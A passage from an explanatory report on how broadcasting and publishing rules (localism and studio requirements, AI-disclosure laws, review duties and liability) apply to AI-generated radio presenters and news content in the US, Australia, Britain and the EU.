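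Ownership caps would not apply to a different kind of concentration, in which separate companies buy scripts and voices from the same AI supplier. Suppose ten stations with equal audiences have ten owners. A concentration index based on ownership would be 1,000, which is low. If eight of the stations use the same service to choose topics and write the talk, an index based on who supplies the scripts would be 6,600.

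A supplier has less control over a station than its owner does, because the station can edit the scripts, change supplier or go back to a human presenter. Nobody needs a government licence to start a rival service, and syndicators and programming consultants have served competing stations for decades. A cap on how many stations a supplier may serve would therefore be hard to justify, and it might not add much variety, because different models tend to give similar answers.

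Dependence on a supplier and shared failure are the stronger reasons for concern. Once a station has dismissed its presenters, it can't easily refuse a price increase, and a false rumour from the service may go out on eight stations at once. Competition authorities can deal with exclusive contracts or with suppliers that make it hard to leave. A broadcaster can protect itself by keeping ownership of its scripts and archives, and by employing at least one person who can go on air when the software fails.

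### The main studio rule

Until 2017 an American station had to keep its main studio in or near the community it served. The FCC also expected at least one manager and one other employee to work there during normal business hours, and the standard fine for breaking the rule was $7,000.

The rule ensured that residents had somebody to complain to, but not that they would hear a local voice. Under Clear Channel, the Boise station could have satisfied it with Hoss Grigg and one colleague, even if every weekday presenter was in another city. The rule also would not have helped in Minot at 1:37 a.m., because it required staff only during business hours.

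The FCC repealed the rule in October 2017 by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that people now contact stations by phone or online, that stations were putting their public records on the internet, and that owners could spend the savings on programmes. The dissenting commissioners feared that stations would leave the towns they were supposed to serve. Stations must still have a local or toll-free telephone number, but calls may go unanswered, as they did in Minot.

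The effect of the repeal is hard to measure because the repeal applied to every station at once, while revenue was falling and large owners were cutting costs anyway. Researchers could compare stations that closed their studios with similar ones that kept them, but weaker stations were probably more likely to close theirs.

### Proposals to keep somebody in the building

In a January 2008 report on localism, the FCC considered requiring somebody to be at every station whenever it was on the air. It also proposed permanent community advisory boards and guidelines on local programming for licence renewals, and asked whether it should limit voice tracking or make stations disclose it. Broadcasters objected strongly to the cost, and the FCC never adopted the plan.

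Opponents of requiring staff whenever a station is on the air had a point about small stations. Suppose a station broadcasts around the clock but has staff for only 50 hours a week. Covering the other 118 hours at $15 an hour would cost about $92,000 a year. A company with six stations in one building could have the same worker cover all of them, at about $15,000 per station. Unless the FCC exempted small owners, a rule meant to protect local radio would have given them another reason to sell to a large company.

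It also would not have guaranteed a warning in an emergency, since somebody was in the building in Minot when the warning failed. A better rule might require each station to have a person on call who can put a warning on the air within, say, ten minutes, and test this at random. Staff could then work remotely, as long as someone answered the phone.

The same approach would suit an AI station, which would have to show that its software could stop the scheduled programme and that a person could correct the software if it misinterpreted something.

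### Local programmes in Australia and Britain

Australia requires local content but not local staff. Most regional commercial radio stations must broadcast at least three hours of local content each business day, though the requirement is much lower for some small stations. Material qualifies if it is hosted or produced in the licence area, or relates to it. A station that changes hands must also meet minimum standards for local news, weather and community announcements.

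The broad definition gives stations flexibility, but it makes the three-hour total a poor measure of service. A local host discussing national politics would count, and so might a voice-tracked show like Geoff Alan's. A station could fill part of the quota with an AI presenter reading road names and weather forecasts, without employing anyone in town. The news standards for stations that change hands are more useful, because they apply when a new owner is most likely to cut the newsroom.

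In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom relaxed such a rule in October 2018. For years it had expected many local FM stations to make seven hours of their weekday daytime programmes locally. It reduced this to three hours, which no longer had to include breakfast, and allowed stations to share studios across larger areas. Within months Global, one of the two largest radio groups, announced national breakfast shows for Capital, Heart and Smooth to replace the local ones.

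This is better evidence than most that a localness rule had kept presenters in work. Global already owned the stations and had the technology to share programmes before the change, and it acted soon after it received permission. The national shows may have been better or more popular than the ones they replaced, so the episode is stronger evidence about jobs than about whether listeners lost out.

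The Media Act 2024 drops the requirement to make programmes locally but still requires local news and information, including news gathered in the area. This distinction is sensible because people still have to gather the news even if software reads it. A regulator could check compliance by asking where a sample of stories came from, although a station could satisfy a weak version of the rule with one reporter covering a very large area.

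### Duties to review AI content

The closest AI counterpart to a staffing rule is a requirement that a person review content before publication. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act encourages such review but does not require it. Publishers that use AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

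The NY FAIR News Act, a New York bill from early 2026, is stricter. As introduced, it would require news organisations to label substantially AI-generated content and to have an employee with editorial authority review it before publication.

Both duties depend on what counts as review. An editor who approves 960 items in an eight-hour day has 30 seconds for each, which is long enough to notice an odd headline but not to check whether a quotation is real. A newspaper could truthfully report that a person had approved every article and still publish many invented quotations.

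Regulators could instead require publishers to record who checked an item and what they checked. For the Chicago Sun-Times reading list, such a record would have shown that nobody had looked up the titles. The requirement would also create paperwork, so it makes more sense for quotations, accusations and emergency information than for every concert listing.

### The Florida contests

American law has never required stations to label voice tracking, but it restricts some of the deceptions that accompany it. Clear Channel ran contests on many stations at once that sounded as if only one station's listeners were taking part. After Florida's attorney general investigated, the company paid the state $80,000 in 2000 and agreed to stop giving that impression.

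The harm was easy to explain. If 5,000 people enter a contest on each of ten stations and they all compete for one prize, each entrant's chance of winning is one in 50,000 rather than one in 5,000. A listener who wrongly believes that a presenter is in Boise couldn't show a court a similar calculation. Florida also didn't need a special rule for radio, because it relied on its general law against deceptive business practices.

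The FCC has its own rule that stations must describe their contests accurately. An older FCC rule came close to covering voice tracking. It required an announcement when a station used recorded material in which time was especially important, or tried to create the impression that recorded events were happening live. Alan's account of a Saturday night that hadn't happened yet seems to fit that description. But the FCC didn't treat the rule as requiring stations to label all tracked shows. In 2008 it asked whether to require disclosure, so it evidently thought stations didn't already have to.

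Radio stations have long had to identify themselves every hour and say when somebody has paid them to broadcast something. A brief statement that a show is recorded would have been technically easy to add.

### Who must label AI content

When newspapers revealed in April 2025 that Thy was synthetic, Australia had no rule requiring stations to tell listeners this about a presenter, so ARN had not broken one by withholding it for six months. Australian commercial radio operates largely under a code of practice that the industry writes and the regulator registers, and disclosure of synthetic voices became an issue while that code was being revised.

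Europe and some American states have passed more general laws. The table gives the main duties that could affect synthetic speech or AI news.

| Law and starting date | Who must act | What they must do | What it means for an AI presenter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, machine-readable marks, August 2026, with more time proposed for existing systems | The company that provides the generator | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Covers the audio, but a listener will not hear the mark |
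| EU AI Act, deepfakes, August 2026 | Whoever uses the system, such as a station | Disclose content that resembles real people or events and could pass as authentic | Probably covers a clone of a real presenter; less clear for an invented one |
| EU AI Act, public-interest text, August 2026 | The publisher | Disclose AI text unless somebody reviews it and takes responsibility | Covers articles; less clear for a script that listeners only hear |
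| California AI Transparency Act, August 2026 | Providers of generators with over a million monthly users | Put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and offer a detection tool | Applies to the toolmaker, not the station |
| New York's synthetic performer law, June 2026 | Whoever produces or creates an advertisement | Disclose synthetic performers | Exempts audio advertisements |

Most of these laws were not written with radio in mind and fit it poorly. A hidden mark may help a streaming service sort its uploads, but it doesn't help someone listening in a car. New York's law would cover a synthetic performer in a restaurant's video advertisement but not in its radio commercial.

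The EU's rule on deepfakes is the most relevant to stations. Ashley Elzinga's clone would probably have needed a label because it resembled a real person. Thy's voice also came from a real person, though listeners had never heard of that person. The three presenters in Kraków were fictional, so it is less clear whether the rule covers them, but the interview with the late Wisława Szymborska looks like the sort of content the rule is meant to cover. Clearly artistic or satirical work still needs a disclosure, but only one that doesn't spoil the work.

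Article 50 also requires publishers to inform people no later than their first exposure to the content. This is awkward for radio because people tune in halfway through a programme, as the Kraków listener who complained may have done. Repeating a label every few minutes would irritate listeners who had already heard it. The name "AI Ashley" was a neat solution because the presenter disclosed that it was AI whenever it said its name.

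Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, and for large companies the limit is the higher of the two. The duties on stations and publishers have applied only since August 2026, so there has been little enforcement to judge them by.

The United States has no equivalent federal rule. In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters to announce when political advertisements contained AI-generated content. Carr, then a commissioner, dissented, and the proposal did not become a rule. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could greatly affect AI developers without requiring stations to tell listeners anything.

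General consumer law still applies. If a company advertises its presenters as "guaranteed human" but secretly uses clones, an attorney general could treat that as deception, as Florida did with the contests. A voluntary promise may therefore give listeners more legal protection than no promise would, but a company can avoid the legal risk by not making one.

### Who answers for a mistake

A broadcaster is responsible for the programmes it airs, even when somebody else made them. In October 2014 *The Bobby Bones Show*, which iHeartMedia syndicated from Nashville to more than 70 stations, played the tones of the Emergency Alert System when there was no emergency. The tones set off alert equipment in several states, and iHeartMedia paid a $1 million penalty the following year.

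The FCC can fine a station's owner, attach conditions to the licence or, in an extreme case, refuse to renew it. Refusal has been so rare since 1996 that it probably frightens few owners. The rule is useful mainly because it holds the owner responsible, so the FCC can act without first working out who made the mistake. The owner can seek compensation from a syndicator or a software company.

Newspapers and websites have no licence that a regulator could revoke. People harmed by an AI-written article can sue for defamation, as they could if a human had written it, but this works only when someone's reputation is at stake and that person can afford a lawyer. Nobody could easily have sued over the invented novels in the Sun-Times, except perhaps the real authors named beside them. A false report that a road is open may endanger people without defaming anyone.

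AI companies' liability for false statements is still unsettled. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon discovered the error and didn't publish the claim. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the answer. The result might have been different if a newspaper had printed the accusation, but then Walters could have sued the newspaper.

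Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also gives American websites broad immunity for what their users post. It does not protect a publisher that writes a false article itself. Its protection is much more doubtful for a company whose own model generates the text, because the company then helps create the content instead of just carrying it.

The EU is updating its product liability law to cover software in products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The law covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it might help somebody injured by a defective AI system. It won't compensate a person for a damaged reputation or a town for poor news coverage.

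Holding the publisher responsible makes sense because it is the last organisation that can stop a mistake, but this works only if penalties are likely enough. Suppose checking an article costs $10 and would catch any serious mistake. If 2 per cent of articles contain a serious mistake that does $2,000 of harm, each check prevents an average of $40 in harm and is worthwhile. But if only one victim in five obtains compensation, the publisher expects to pay $8 per unchecked article, and saves money by not checking.

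Regulators could change that calculation by auditing a sample of articles, or by requiring a prominent correction whenever someone proves a mistake. A correction costs less than a lawsuit and helps readers who would never have sued.

### Free speech and cost

American courts have let the government regulate broadcasters more than other publishers because there are not enough frequencies for everyone. In *Red Lion* (1969) the Supreme Court upheld a rule that made stations give airtime to people they had attacked on air. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, it struck down a similar rule for newspapers. If a state required a newspaper to publish three hours of local material a day, courts would probably strike down the requirement for the same reason, even if AI wrote the entire paper.

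Courts generally allow the government to require plain factual statements in advertising, but whether it can require labels on news is a harder question, because a publisher may object to being told how to describe its own work. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election deepfakes, partly because the label it required on parody videos was so large that it could have filled the whole screen.

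The argument is weaker against rules for the companies that sell AI tools, since a hidden mark doesn't change what a newspaper publishes or a station broadcasts. It is weaker still against punishing specific deceptions after they happen, because false claims made to sell something have little protection. In the Florida case, no regulator had to judge whether a programme was good or local enough. Both approaches leave more AI content unlabelled, but they are harder for a government to use against news organisations it dislikes.

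Cost is a stronger argument against requiring review than against requiring labels. A station can add "AI" to a presenter's name for almost nothing, but checking five hours of speech a day takes somebody's time. Review would burden small publishers most, and the newspaper audit found that they already use AI more than large ones. A strict rule could lead some of them to drop coverage they can afford only because software writes it.

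One reply is to base the duty on the possible harm rather than the company's size. A small newspaper could publish a labeled list of concerts without checking it, but would have to check a report that accused somebody of a crime. A mistake in a small town can do as much damage as one in a city, and the victim may have nowhere else to publish a denial.

Listeners would also learn nothing from a label that appeared on nearly every programme, which would soon happen if a station had to announce every use of AI, including transcription and spelling correction. Experience with voice tracking suggests a more useful test is whether listeners would be surprised to learn how the station made the show. Few people would mind that software had corrected a presenter's notes, but more would want to know that the presenter they write to doesn't exist.
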